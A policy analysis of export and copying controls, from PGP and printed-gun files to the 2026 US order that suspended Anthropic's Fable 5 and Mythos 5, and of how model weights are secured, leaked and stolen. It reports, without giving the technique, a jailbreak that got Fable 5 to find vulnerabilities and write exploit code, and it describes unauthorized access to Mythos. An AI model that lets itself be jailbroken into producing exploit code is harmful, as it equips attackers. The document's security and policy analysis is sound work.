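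In June 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. He explains in *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann* that a Senate bill had called for officials to have access to encrypted messages, and that he gave PGP away so that it would spread before the law could change. Within a few years people were using it all over the world.

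The US Customs Service spent three years investigating Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP. According to Charles Arthur, the science correspondent of the Independent, the maximum sentence for exporting such software without a licence was 51 months in prison. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996. IEEE Cipher's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) reports that Zimmermann had always denied putting the program on the internet himself, and that prosecutors declined to charge anyone else over the posting. Anyone with a copy of a free program can export it, which makes the exporter hard to identify.

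Diffie and Landau suspect that a book also influenced the decision. In March 1995 MIT Press published the complete source code of PGP in a typeface that a scanner could read. Zimmermann had expected that banning the export of a book found in any library would be politically difficult. The publisher had asked the State Department to confirm that the book was free of export controls, but received no answer. Distributors sold it abroad anyway, according to *new source of PGP sourcecode* (Hortmann, 1995), a message from a German mathematician who was scanning his copy.

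Activists repeated the exercise in 1997 with a new version, PGP 5.0. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* describes how they took 6,000 pages of code, printed in 12 volumes, to Norway. *Text Formatting in Literary Works* (Antonomasia, 1997) recounts how about 80 volunteers then corrected the scanning errors until the program worked. IEEE Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported* notes that the code had already appeared on a Dutch website, but nobody there had claimed that its export was legal. The volunteers' work therefore did little to make the program more available, and mainly helped people who wanted a copy they could defend in court.

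*Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS), exempted printed source code but controlled the same code on a disk. The bureau knew about this gap and reserved the option of controlling print that a machine could scan, but the government relaxed encryption controls in 2000, before the bureau had used that option.

### The free speech cases

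Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption method online. He sued instead of applying for a licence, and argued that the government could not make him ask permission to publish. In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other. It found the licensing system unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadlines, and rejected applicants could not go to court. The dissenting judge argued that most people use encryption code to protect their messages, and that exporting it is closer to conduct than to speech.

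In September 1999 the court withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could hear the case, and in January 2000 it sent the case back to the original judges because the export rules had changed. The Commerce Department then told Bernstein that he could post his code.

A judge in Washington upheld the State Department's refusal to let the engineer Philip Karn export a disk containing code that anyone could export in a book, because the government's concern was what the disk could do. In April 2000 an appeals court held, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, that the Constitution protects source code as speech. But it added that security interests might still justify controls, and left that question to the lower court. The litigation never produced a lasting appeals court ruling that the controls were unconstitutional.

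### What copying, commerce and free speech each contributed

Copying made it impossible to keep encryption from anyone determined to get it. But copying alone cannot explain why the export controls ended, because PGP spread abroad in 1991 and the controls lasted until 2000.

Export controls on encryption lasted because they still worked on companies. Diffie and Landau point out that a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and did not want to build two versions of each product. The controls therefore weakened the encryption in ordinary products both abroad and in the United States. This also suited the intelligence agencies, which had to decide in a fraction of a second whether to record a message. If only a few people encrypted their email, the encryption marked their messages as worth recording. Widespread encryption, even if it was weak, would have overwhelmed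 the system. A free program that only enthusiasts installed therefore did much less damage to surveillance than encryption in widely used products would have.

The policy came under more commercial pressure once companies and their customers began doing business online. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which offered strong encryption. They also cite an advisory committee's finding that the German company Brokat had won half of the European internet banking market after offering stronger encryption than American browsers could. The survey counted products, not sales, and a group that lobbied for looser controls helped fund it. But even if the count was much too high, foreign customers would still have had many alternatives to American products.

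By 1999 a bill to loosen the controls had 258 co-sponsors in the House of Representatives, more than half its members. That September, as the bill was heading for a vote, the Clinton administration announced that it would loosen the controls itself. Diffie and Landau, who worked for a computer company, add that Vice President Gore needed Silicon Valley's support for his presidential campaign. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* says the new rules appeared to satisfy industry, and Congress took the bill no further.

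The controls also depended on foreign governments. In 1998 the United States persuaded 32 other countries to keep controls on mass-market encryption products with keys longer than 64 bits, but each country could apply the agreement as it chose. Revelations about American eavesdropping then gave Europeans a reason to want strong encryption. The European Union freed trade in encryption products among its members and close partners in June 2000, and the United States followed with similar changes a month later.

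Free speech law probably mattered most for source code. The government had good reason to fear losing in the Supreme Court, and the new rules let it avoid a ruling there. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let developers post open source code without a review if they told the bureau where it was. Also under the rule, posting code where anyone could download it did not count as knowing about a forbidden export. In practice, the bureau stopped holding developers responsible for where later copies went. Restrictions on seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, formally remained in force.

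Commerce therefore seems to best explain why finished products were freed from the controls, while copying and free speech together explain how open source code was treated. The controls had delayed the spread of strong encryption for years, but mainly by restricting companies that the government could identify and punish.

### Shared lists of child abuse images

Controls on copyable goods have worked better for images of child sexual abuse, which nearly every government bans and nearly every large company wants to remove. Clearing houses such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States keep lists of hashes, short codes computed from known images. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters one pixel, but PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009, produces hashes that stay similar when someone resizes or lightly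 edits an image.

When a user uploads a picture, the company computes its hash and checks it against the list. If the hash is on the list, the company can block the picture and close the account. US law requires companies to report such material when they find it but does not require them to search for it.

The US centre received about 36 million reports in 2023, roughly four-fifths of them from Facebook and Instagram. Reports fell to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because the centre began to combine related ones. These figures show that companies detect a great many copies, but not what share of all copies they detect. The figures also include repeated reports of the same images.

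The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reports that the share of known material hosted in Britain fell from 18% in 1996 to less than 1% by 2003 and has stayed there. Much of the hosting moved to other countries, so the fall measures success only in Britain. Hash lists also miss new images, and companies cannot check messages on their servers if only the sender and recipient can read them.

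### Files for printed guns

In May 2013 the American group Defense Distributed posted files for a plastic pistol that anyone with a suitable 3D printer could make. Within days, the State Department told the group to take the files down because it might have broken arms export rules. People had already downloaded them more than 100,000 times, and copies soon appeared on file-sharing sites.

Defense Distributed sued, with arguments much like Bernstein's. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the restrictions during the case, partly because files posted in the meantime would stay online forever. The government settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication, but a judge in Seattle blocked the settlement after several states objected. In 2020 control of many such files passed to the Commerce Department, which requires a licence to post files that a printer can use directly.

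It is hard to tell whether these restrictions reduced the number of printed guns. Police in about 20 American cities recovered some 30 printed guns in 2020 and more than 300 in 2024, according to figures collected by Everytown, a group that campaigns for gun control. Printers and designs improved over those years, so the rise doesn't prove that the restrictions had no effect. They may deter casual users but do little to stop people who know where to look.

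### Takedowns of pirated films

Copyright owners have more evidence about what works, because they can count sales. Since 1998, US law has protected websites from liability for what users upload if the sites remove infringing copies when the owner complains. This is a form of enforced self-regulation. Owners also ask courts to close or block the worst sites.

In January 2012 the United States shut down Megaupload, a large file-hosting service. The economists Brett Danaher and Michael Smith compared 12 countries where its use had varied, and estimated that the closure raised two film studios' digital revenue by 6.5% to 8.5%. With Rahul Telang and others, they later studied British orders to block piracy sites. Blocking only The Pirate Bay in 2012 did not increase use of legal services, because users went to other piracy sites. Blocking 53 sites in 2014 increased use of paid services by 7%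 to 12%. The film industry's trade association gave money to the university programme behind this research, but the finding about The Pirate Bay did not favour the industry.

A German case produced a weaker result. Police closed the streaming site kino.to in 2011, and a study by Luis Aguiar, Jörg Claussen and Christian Peukert found that piracy among its users fell by about 30% for four weeks. New sites then replaced it, and legal services gained little.

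### When partial control is enough

The cases differ in how widely people condemn the copied good, how many hosts carry it, and whether one surviving copy defeats the purpose of the control.

| Good | Shared condemnation | Few hosts | Does one surviving copy defeat the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child abuse images | Nearly universal | Partly, because large platforms carry many copies | No, because removing each copy spares the victim some harm |
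| Pirated films | Strong among companies, weak among users | Partly | No, because studios gain from each person who pays |
| Gun files | Weak, even within the United States | No | Yes, for anyone determined to print a gun |
| Encryption software | Weak | Yes for commercial products, no for PGP | Yes for keeping it from a particular enemy, no for keeping most messages readable |

Gatekeepers are willing to act without being forced when a good is widely condemned. Facebook searches for child abuse images although US law does not require it to, whereas respectable publishers and universities helped spread the encryption program PGP, which was not widely condemned. Gatekeepers' cooperation also has more effect when only a few of them host the good. If there are many hosts, or none, users can get around a refusal, as they did with Tornado Cash, whose programs kept running after the companies around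 it complied.

The purpose of the control probably matters most. Film studios can tolerate millions of illegal copies if enough people find paying easier, but a government that wants to keep a dangerous design from one capable group cannot let that group get even one copy. The encryption controls had both kinds of purpose, so people could reasonably call them a success and a failure at the same time.

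The same distinction applies to model weights, though this is an inference from other goods. Pressure on hosts could make a published model less convenient and keep many businesses from using it. It would do little to stop a foreign government or a skilled criminal group that needs only one copy and has the hardware to run it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) considers any one country's restrictions unlikely to contain open weights, and warns that they may push users towards places where nobody can monitor them. That warning is strongest for models that are already public, because before the first release or leak a government can still limit how many parties hold the weights.

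## United States controls on model weights and model access, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS issued a rule to limit who could hold the weights of the most powerful AI models, but it never enforced the rule. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered one company to stop foreigners from using two of its models over the internet, and the company complied within hours.

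### The control on weights that BIS never enforced

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was mostly about chips, but it also put model weights on the US control list for the first time, under classification number 4E091. The classification covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about five times the outside estimates for GPT-4. That much training would take some 32,000 Nvidia H100s three months at 40% of their top speed on 16-bit numbers.

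Anyone sending such weights abroad needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse. Companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries could receive them without a licence on certain conditions. A version of the foreign direct product rule extended the control to weights trained abroad on chips covered by US law. The cases below are invented.

| Weights | Treatment under the January 2025 rule |
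|---|---|
| Closed model, 2 × 10²⁶ operations, sent from California to a Brazilian company | Licence needed, normally refused |
| The same model, sent to a British company in London | Allowed under the exception, on conditions |
| Closed model, 5 × 10²⁵ operations, sent to the Brazilian company | Not covered |
| Model of 2 × 10²⁶ operations, published for anyone to download | Not covered |
| Closed model, 2 × 10²⁶ operations, trained by an Emirati company on H100s and sent to Brazil | Licence needed, because of the chips |

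BIS also left out closed models that were weaker than the best open ones, since a buyer who was refused the closed model could download an open one instead. Because the rule excluded open weights, a developer that could not get a licence for one Brazilian customer could lawfully publish the same weights for everybody. Few companies would give away a model that was expensive to train just to avoid a licence, so this was probably not much of a loophole. But the exclusion meant that the rule could slow the spread of a capability only until somebody published an open model that had it.

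The product rule would have been hard to apply because nobody can reliably tell from a file of weights which chips produced it. BIS would have needed the developer's records or an informant. BIS's leverage over a foreign developer would have come from the developer's need for more chips.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule because it "stifled American innovation" (quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*). The text stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS removed 4E091 along with its product rule and the exception for allied companies, according to Holland & Knight. BIS apparently did not replace the control on weights, so there is no evidence of how well such a control would work.

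BIS can still send a company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company without a general rule. WilmerHale notes that the November rule added a provision for such letters. By then the Commerce Department had used one to control an AI model.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners, for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government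 learned of their report.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, Anthropic needed a licence before giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

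The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. It apologised to customers the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which called the order a misunderstanding.

Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests.

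On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list. According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026), the exemption included foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. But the letter did not apply to Fable 5, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes. For four days, selected organisations could use Mythos 5 while Fable 5, which had more safeguards, stayed offline. This makes sense if officials worried as much about who was using the models as about what the models could do.

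The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable future models and to tell them about serious jailbreaks. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

OpenAI accepted restrictions without receiving such a letter, as far as is publicly known. HSF Kramer cites reports that the administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its new model GPT-5.6. On 26 June OpenAI released the model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and described this as a short-term step.

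An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release. The order expressly does not create a licensing requirement. But Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global (2026). A developer that has seen the government shut down a competitor's product will find it harder to refuse a request.

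### How dangerous the jailbreak was

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could help someone operate a cyber weapon, and the letter was a last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* relays a similar claim from an unnamed official, who said that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. Kessler told Congress that the letter was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, although another part of the Commerce Department does such assessments.

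Anthropic disagreed about the facts. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the shutdown denied attackers very little that they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a stake in the result.

The tests also cover only the jailbreak that Amazon found. Fable 5 runs on the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic also expects somebody to eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, which would remove the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. The government could reasonably treat a small failure as a warning of a large one. Anthropic thought that withdrawing a product over every small failure would stop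 the industry from releasing models. It said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

### Whether a model is a controlled item

According to Mayer Brown, the letter relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of BIS's regulations lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

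Both provisions apply only to items that the export laws cover. Rozenshtein thinks model weights fit best because they are the actual technology. But the weights never left Anthropic's servers, so a control on them alone would have affected only foreign employees with access to the file. Lutnick's letter named the models themselves. Mayer Brown knows of no earlier case in which the department treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not identify that item.

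Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for building a controlled hacking tool, could meet the definition. This would avoid the problem, since users clearly do receive the answers. Harvard Law Review replies that the letter did not mention outputs or specify which controlled items they would help to make. The theory would also justify blocking only some answers, not a whole model that most users want for help with ordinary work.

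The same essay suggests that the exemption for published software might have covered Anthropic. This seems doubtful, because Anthropic had sold access to millions of people but had never let anyone download the model weights and pass them on.

BIS could fix most of these problems by writing a new classification. Mayer Brown proposes using category 0Y521, which exists for items that BIS wants to control before it has decided where they permanently belong on the control list. Developers would then know what level of capability concerns the government. The old classification was still formally in the regulations in June 2026, but the administration had disowned it, and it covered model weights but not access to models.

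### Whether using a model remotely is an export

BIS has advised since a 2009 opinion that renting out computing capacity is not an export. In 2011 it concluded that a cloud provider did not need deemed-export licences for foreign employees who maintain its systems, and in a third opinion, in 2014, it reaffirmed the earlier position. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS has not treated foreigners' use of software on a US server as an export, as long as they could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

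This description closely fits a user of Fable 5. All three advisory opinions were still on the BIS website when the letter arrived, though such opinions are weaker than statutes and BIS can change its position.

For foreigners inside the United States, the department also needed to show that Anthropic was "releasing" technology or source code to them. BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical access to technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology. According to the Harvard Law Review, a person who types a question into Fable 5 and reads the answer learns nothing about its weights, architecture or source code.

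The government's best reply is that foreign users may distil a model, as Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign developers of doing to its models. Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to object code, which the deemed-export rule leaves out even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. This is convincing as a reading of the regulations but less so as policy, because distillation may give a competitor much more than reverse engineering usually does. Even then, an order against every foreign user is a clumsy remedy, because distillation takes a very large number of queries and a provider can look for that pattern in its records.

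BIS later argued that a change in the use of rented chips is a transfer of the hardware. That argument does not work for a model on American servers, because no hardware has gone abroad. This step looks like the weakest of the three in the government's argument.

### Whether a rule on military intelligence can cover every foreigner

Mayer Brown accepts that, given the models' reported capabilities, there was public evidence of a risk from foreign military-intelligence services. But it finds no precedent for using that risk to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

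The order is easiest to defend as a measure against diversion. A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a company in France without Anthropic knowing. But the same argument would justify a worldwide ban on almost anything sensitive that a company sells online. It also does not explain why the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, whose identities the company knew. Lutnick exempted those employees for Mythos 5 two weeks later, which suggests a narrower order was possible from the start.

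The power over emerging technologies has no such link to particular countries, but the statute requires consultation between agencies and public notice. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had met these requirements (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later confirmed that there had been no review by other agencies, and said that an is-informed letter does not need one.

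His answer fits the regulation on military intelligence better than it fits the statute. The government needed to act both quickly and broadly. The regulation lets it send a letter quickly but covers only certain countries, while the statute can apply more widely but seems to require a slower process.

Sanctions law might not have worked better. The Treasury already bans the supply of some cloud services to Russia, but the sanctions statute exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

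### Congress and the courts have not settled it

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. The debate, in Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), does not support the June letter. The sponsor, Mike Lawler, said that export controls as written do not apply to remote access. Another supporter, Gabe Amo, said only that the law does not "explicitly" cover it. A court might conclude that BIS lacked the power, or that the House wanted to remove a doubt, but one chamber's views about an older law are weak evidence either way.

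If it became law, the bill would settle much of the dispute in the government's favour. It covers any "foreign person" who uses a controlled item remotely over a network, if the Commerce Secretary finds that this could pose a serious risk. One supporter told the House that the bill was about people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the text lists no countries. BIS would still have to show that a model is an item under its jurisdiction.

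The Senate version, which WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act* lists under Senator David McCormick's name, went to the banking committee in December 2025 and was still there in June 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to add a related measure, the AI Overwatch Act, to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The act includes provisions, backed by McCormick, to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres. As reported, these provisions are about chips, so they could become law without settling whether using a model is an export.

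The only known lawsuit ended without a ruling. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked the court to cancel the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, that the model was integral to its product, and that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows. Legion dropped the case once access returned. According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of Legion's lawyers said the question had been whether an agency could cut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

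Anthropic itself never sued over the order. HSF Kramer thinks negotiating may be faster than suing, and Anthropic's negotiations took 18 days. The government can therefore impose such an order and withdraw it before a judge decides whether it was lawful.

### Control of a service, not of a file

Whatever its legal basis, the order made two of the most capable models in the world unavailable within hours, without inspectors, customs officers or help from any foreign government. This was possible because Anthropic controlled access to the servers. Customers also reached Fable 5 through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but even so, only a handful of companies controlled access, all of them American.

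The order was crude because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it had to cut off Americans as well. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on users' citizenship. That could make a future order more precise, but a spy with an American accomplice would still pass the check, and honest customers would have to hand over more personal information.

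The case does not show that the government could stop someone from using a copy of the weights they already held, because switching off Anthropic's servers would not have disabled that copy. The letter also banned sending the models themselves abroad, but nobody is known to have tried, so that ban went untested.

Even controlling the service did not remove the capability from the market. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could also reproduce the exploit in Anthropic's tests, and the letter did not apply to Moonshot.

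### The cost to allies and to American companies

Allies complained mostly about how suddenly access ended. Woodward and Rogoyski, who work at a British university, point out that businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost the models without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. They conclude that access to the best models is a privilege that the producing country can withdraw within days, even from allies. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, argues that an order meant to stop cyberattacks hurt the people who defend against them.

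The immediate damage to allies' security was probably modest. Woodward and Rogoyski note that most successful intrusions exploit basic failings such as unpatched software, which defenders can fix without Mythos 5. They worry more about later years, when defenders may depend on such models. Few countries could then build replacements, because the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year and two countries control about 90% of the computing power. They recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access, run more models on their own hardware and keep open-weight models in reserve.

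The economic criticism is that customers will pay less for a service that Washington can switch off. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, expects the loss of trust to outlast the order. It reports that the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged its customers to use open weights. These announcements show that competitors saw an opportunity, but they don't show how many customers left. Rozenshtein thinks the administration wanted a quick settlement partly because it, too, worried that a long ban could shake confidence in American AI.

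Members of Congress objected to policy made through private letters to single companies. Kessler told them he expected more rules on the release of advanced models, but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Letters are useful in an emergency because a general rule can take months to write. But foreign customers can't plan around a letter they haven't seen, and the safest response for many is to download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. If enough do, the United States will have less control over how people abroad use AI than it had before the order.

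## Closed, stolen and open weights tested against the three instruments

The Commerce Department could shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 quickly because Anthropic still held the weights. How much professional exclusion, payment bans and extraterritorial law can do about a model depends mainly on whether the developer has kept its weights private, lost them to a thief or published them.

### Weights the developer still holds

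Closed weights have few holders, usually the developer and the cloud companies that run the model for its customers. Anyone else who wants the file has to get it from one of them. The holders lose little revenue by refusing to hand it over, because most developers earn their money from hosted access and don't want to sell the file, but guarding it is harder than refusing to share it.

The usual yardstick comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, lists 38 distinct methods of attack in its summary of the same name, including bribing staff, exploiting unpatched software and tampering with equipment before delivery. The report also defines five security levels.

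| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry task force on Level 5, informally estimated in her talk *Security* that most leading developers were just finishing Level 2 or moving into Level 3 in May 2025. That estimate is now old. She also said that some researchers still kept weights on their laptops.

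Public commitments were no stronger. In his 2025 essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo writes that Google DeepMind planned only Level 2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI promised no specific measures for comparable models. He says companies underinvest in security because other people would bear much of the harm from a theft, and because a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't.

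Nevo wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of a leading model and defend it against the most capable states. A year later, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argued that developers could build a Level 5 data centre with proven technology if it only ran models that were already trained. The design divides the system into isolated parts and connects them through data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. The software stays fixed, few people may enter, and outside connections are limited. RAND recommends such centres for national security and emergency response. A company that updates its products every few weeks for millions of customers could hardly work this way, so its best-selling models will probably stay at a lower security level.

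Professional exclusion could help most with staff and contractors. Nevo wants the US government to help screen people who have access to weights, and cites nuclear industry rules as a precedent. Thiergart warns that government security clearances take too long for AI companies, which also employ many foreigners in critical positions. A developer can dismiss an engineer who copies weights, but the next employer may not know why the engineer left. A shared register of such dismissals would be the closest equivalent to taking away a surgeon's licence, but no AI industry body is known to keep one. A register would need a fair appeal procedure, and competition lawyers would worry about rival employers agreeing on whom not to hire.

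Contractors are a weakness. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in April 2026 outsiders gained access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had described as too dangerous to release. AllSides (2026), under the same title, relays Bloomberg's account that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using information that hackers had taken from the start-up Mercor. As far as is known, they could use the model but did not get its weights, so Anthropic could still close their access.

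Developers' contracts can require cloud hosts to encrypt model weights, limit which employees can open them, report breaches and admit auditors. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* suggests a common standard that governments could use in procurement and export rules, and that companies could show investors and insurers they meet. If lenders and insurers refused to finance or cover data centres that fell short, they would probably achieve more than a ban on paying for closed weights, because there is hardly any trade in them.

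Of the three instruments, extraterritorial law is the easiest to apply here. The main holders of the leading American models are American companies, and BIS could restore its abandoned licence requirement for weights with a rule that a few of them would have to obey. BIS would need foreign cooperation only for copies held abroad.

Even if a developer kept its weights file perfectly secure, a rival who learned how the model was trained might be able to train a similar one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways to steal this know-how. It is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and even a brief conversation can pass some of it on. In October 2026 the blogger thezvi reported in *AI #192* that security testers had used weaknesses in outside companies' products to break into Anthropic's internal Slack,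 the kind of place where engineers discuss such know-how.

### Stolen and leaked weights

The best-known leak happened in 2023, after Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied and signed restrictive terms. Copies soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central server, and on Hugging Face, a public library of AI models (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, *Self-Destructing Models*, 2023). Programmers then ran versions with billions of parameters on a MacBook Pro. Meta sent takedown notices, but these could not remove the file from BitTorrent. In July 2023 Meta published the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

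The French developer Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when an employee of one of its customers posted a compressed copy of an older model. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that the copy was genuine. Mistral had given the file to the customer, so stronger defences on its own servers would not have prevented the leak.

Most later incidents have not involved finished weights. In early 2026 Anthropic accidentally released 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). In May a group called TeamPCP stole 450 code repositories from Mistral. OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) reports that the stolen material included training data, and that Mistral said its core systems were unaffected. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* puts the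 stolen material at about 5 gigabytes, far too little to hold a large model.

The closest thing to a documented theft of weights since then is the breach of Fireworks AI, an American company that runs and customises models for more than 10,000 customers. Intruders used stolen credentials in early October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that they got in again on 24 October through a cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines. Fireworks at first found no sign that anyone had reached customers' models, but later admitted that for a few accounts the breach had affected "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models", as quoted in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) describes the incomplete models as unfinished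 model weights.

The thieves seem to have wanted access to AI models rather than the weights. TechRadar calls the attack "LLMjacking", in which criminals use or resell access that someone else pays for. Unfinished weights from a few customers may be worth little, but the case shows that files can be stolen through a supplier's supplier.

No theft of a leading closed model's finished weights was publicly known by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because a government that had stolen them would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

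A payment ban can affect thieves who want to sell, but not a state that steals weights for its own use. TeamPCP asked only about $25,000 for the Mistral files and threatened to publish them for free if nobody bought them. A ban would make the next theft less profitable, but it might also have made TeamPCP more likely to publish, because honest rivals would not have bought the files. Paying the thieves would be no safer, since they could keep a copy.

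If they recognise a stolen model, cloud operators and repositories can refuse to carry it, and established companies would probably avoid it to protect their reputation. To help identify stolen copies, a developer can hide a watermark in the file or compare a suspect model's answers with those of its own model, but it can't compare answers if the thief never offers the model to outsiders.

US law on economic espionage can cover theft committed abroad if part of the offence took place in the United States, such as breaking into an American server. A hacker in a country that refuses extradition can ignore this law, but a data centre in Singapore that knowingly ran a stolen model would risk its contracts and its supply of chips. Trade secret law protects only information that is still secret, so once the file has spread across the internet, a developer will struggle to use that law against people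 who had no part in the theft.

### Published weights and the libraries that carry them

When a developer publishes weights, people can download them without paying, so a payment ban has no sale to block. But cloud companies charge for running open models, and developers such as Moonshot sell hosted access to models that they also give away. A government could ban those payments, which would make an open model less convenient for ordinary businesses but would not affect anyone who runs the model on their own machines.

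Libraries have somewhat more control. Hugging Face can take down a file, close an account, or make users identify themselves and accept terms before downloading. One developer trained a model on posts from the forum 4chan and used it to post there. Hugging Face disabled downloads of the model in June 2022, but people who had already downloaded it kept their copies.

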